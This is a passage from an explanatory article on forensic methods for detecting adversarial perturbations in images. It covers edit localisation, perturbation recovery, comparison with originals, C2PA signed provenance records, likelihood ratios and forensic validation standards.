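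TruFor, a network published in 2023 that localises edits, combines the visible picture with a learned trace of the camera's noise and processing. It outputs a map of the pixels that seem inconsistent with the rest of the image, a map of how reliable the first map is, and an overall score. If someone pastes a figure from another camera's photograph into a crowd, the noise in that region may differ from the rest. A saliency map would show only whether a classifier had used the figure.

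Edit localisation is better suited to splicing and other local forgeries than to a perturbation that affects the whole image, which may leave no untouched area for comparison. Compression and resizing also weaken camera traces. An innocent local edit, such as a blurred number plate, can produce the same kind of inconsistency as a malicious one.

### Recovering the change, and comparing with an original

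Some researchers try to recover the perturbation or identify the attack that produced it, work that a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, calls "reverse engineering of deceptions". In one approach, they train a network to estimate the clean image, then subtract that estimate from the suspect image. If a pixel has brightness 108 in the suspect image and the network estimates 101, the recovered change is 7 levels.

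A cleaning network also removes film grain, fur and other fine detail, which can be mistaken for a perturbation. An examiner could check whether removing the recovered pattern changes the label and restoring it brings the wrong label back. But cleaning alone can change a label, as the earlier blur test showed.

If the original is available, the examiner can subtract it from the suspect image to measure the change. The examiner then has to determine whether someone computed that change to fool a model. *RAID* suggests how to test this. Random noise within the same limits lowered the AUC of detectors not used in the attack by an average of 10% to 16%, while the computed perturbations lowered it by 65% to 87%.

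An examiner could compare the difference between the suspect image and the original with many control patterns of the same size. Suppose adding the difference to the original changes the classifier's label from "dog" to "ostrich", and none of 999 random rearrangements of it does. If all 1,000 arrangements had been equally likely to occur, the probability that only the actual one would change the label this way would be at most 1 in 1,000. This result would be much stronger evidence of a computed attack than a shift in the map. The controls should also include ordinary recompressed and resized copies, because compression errors aren't random but follow the picture's content.

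The comparison works only if the two files are aligned. Cropping, resizing or recompressing either copy creates differences throughout the image, often larger than the perturbation. The examiner also has to establish which file came first.

### Signed provenance records

A signed record can help show whether an image was altered. A camera or editing program computes a short code called a hash from the image data and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recompute the hash. Changing one pixel by one level changes the hash, so the check doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the perturbation. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose records can also list later edits.

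A valid signature shows that the signed data haven't changed since signing, provided the key is secure, but someone could have added a perturbation before signing or photographed a scene that contained an adversarial patch. A missing signature is weak evidence of tampering, since many cameras don't create signatures and many platforms remove them.

Recompressing or resizing an image changes its hash, so it no longer matches the original. If the software making the change signs a record of it, the image's history can continue. Otherwise, the mismatch shows that the file changed but not whether the change was malicious.

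The table compares what an examiner needs for each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What it needs | What it can support | After recompression or resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency or attention map | The target model, or a very similar one | Which areas to examine further | The attack may no longer work, so the map may look normal |
| Noise residuals | Images with a similar processing history | Unusual pixel patterns | Traces may disappear or change |
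| Edit localisation | An area that still has its original traces | A local edit | Camera traces weaken |
| Recovered perturbation | A good estimate of the clean image | A possible attack pattern | The estimate mixes the attack with compression errors |
| Comparison with an original | An authenticated original and the target model | The exact change and its effect on the model | Differences appear throughout the image |
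| Signed record | A valid signature and a trusted key | No change since signing | The check fails unless the software records the change |

Several weak signals can support one another, but an examiner can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the signals are independent both among altered images and among clean ones. Two detectors with ratios of 32 each would then give a combined ratio of 1,024. If both respond to the same faint texture, the second may add almost no evidence.

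### What forensic standards ask of a method

In its guideline on evaluative reporting, ENFSI, the European network of forensic institutes, asks examiners to consider at least two competing explanations and report how probable the findings are under each. In the United States, the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) recommends that laboratories run validation tests on a tool before using it, and federal courts may consider a method's known or potential error rate. By these standards, a method should have measured error rates, be tested on material like that in the case, and produce results that another examiner can reproduce.

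Some map-based detectors have error rates for particular attacks and datasets, but other researchers may not be able to reproduce them. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUCs of 92.8% and 100% on small colour photographs for a detector that uses principal components rather than a map, but Carlini and Wagner later found no difference between clean and attacked photographs with the same approach. There is no known error rate for an examiner who looks at a map and judges it misplaced, because nobody seems to have tested people on this task.

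There has also been little validation on images like those in real cases. An examiner might receive a recompressed photograph of several million pixels that the classifier mislabelled for an unknown reason, whereas the detector trials described earlier mostly used much easier images. A suitable trial would include compressed and resized images, ordinary classifier mistakes and attacks not used in training.

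Reproducibility is easier to achieve, though a reproducible map may still be misleading. The examiner can keep the original file and record the exact model parameters, the class being mapped, the map method and its settings, the threshold, the software versions and any random seed. Without these details, another examiner could obtain a different map from the same image. The dispute over AmI showed that one setting, or even the operating system, could change a detector's result.

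The 2025 NIST taxonomy lists three main classes of defence that have proved resilient against these attacks: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which combines a model's answers on many noisy copies of an image) and formal verification. Detectors aren't on the list, but that judgment concerns protecting systems from attackers who can adapt, so it doesn't apply to examining an image whose maker knew nothing of the detector.

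With the 96% detection rate and 3% false-alarm rate, an examiner could at most report that a flag is about 32 times as probable for an image altered by the tested attack as for a clean image like those in the test. The report would also have to state that this ratio doesn't apply to other attacks. An examiner with only a map that looks wrong has no such ratio to report. The map can still point to a region worth testing, for example with the covering and pasting tests used for patches, and those results could support a finding.
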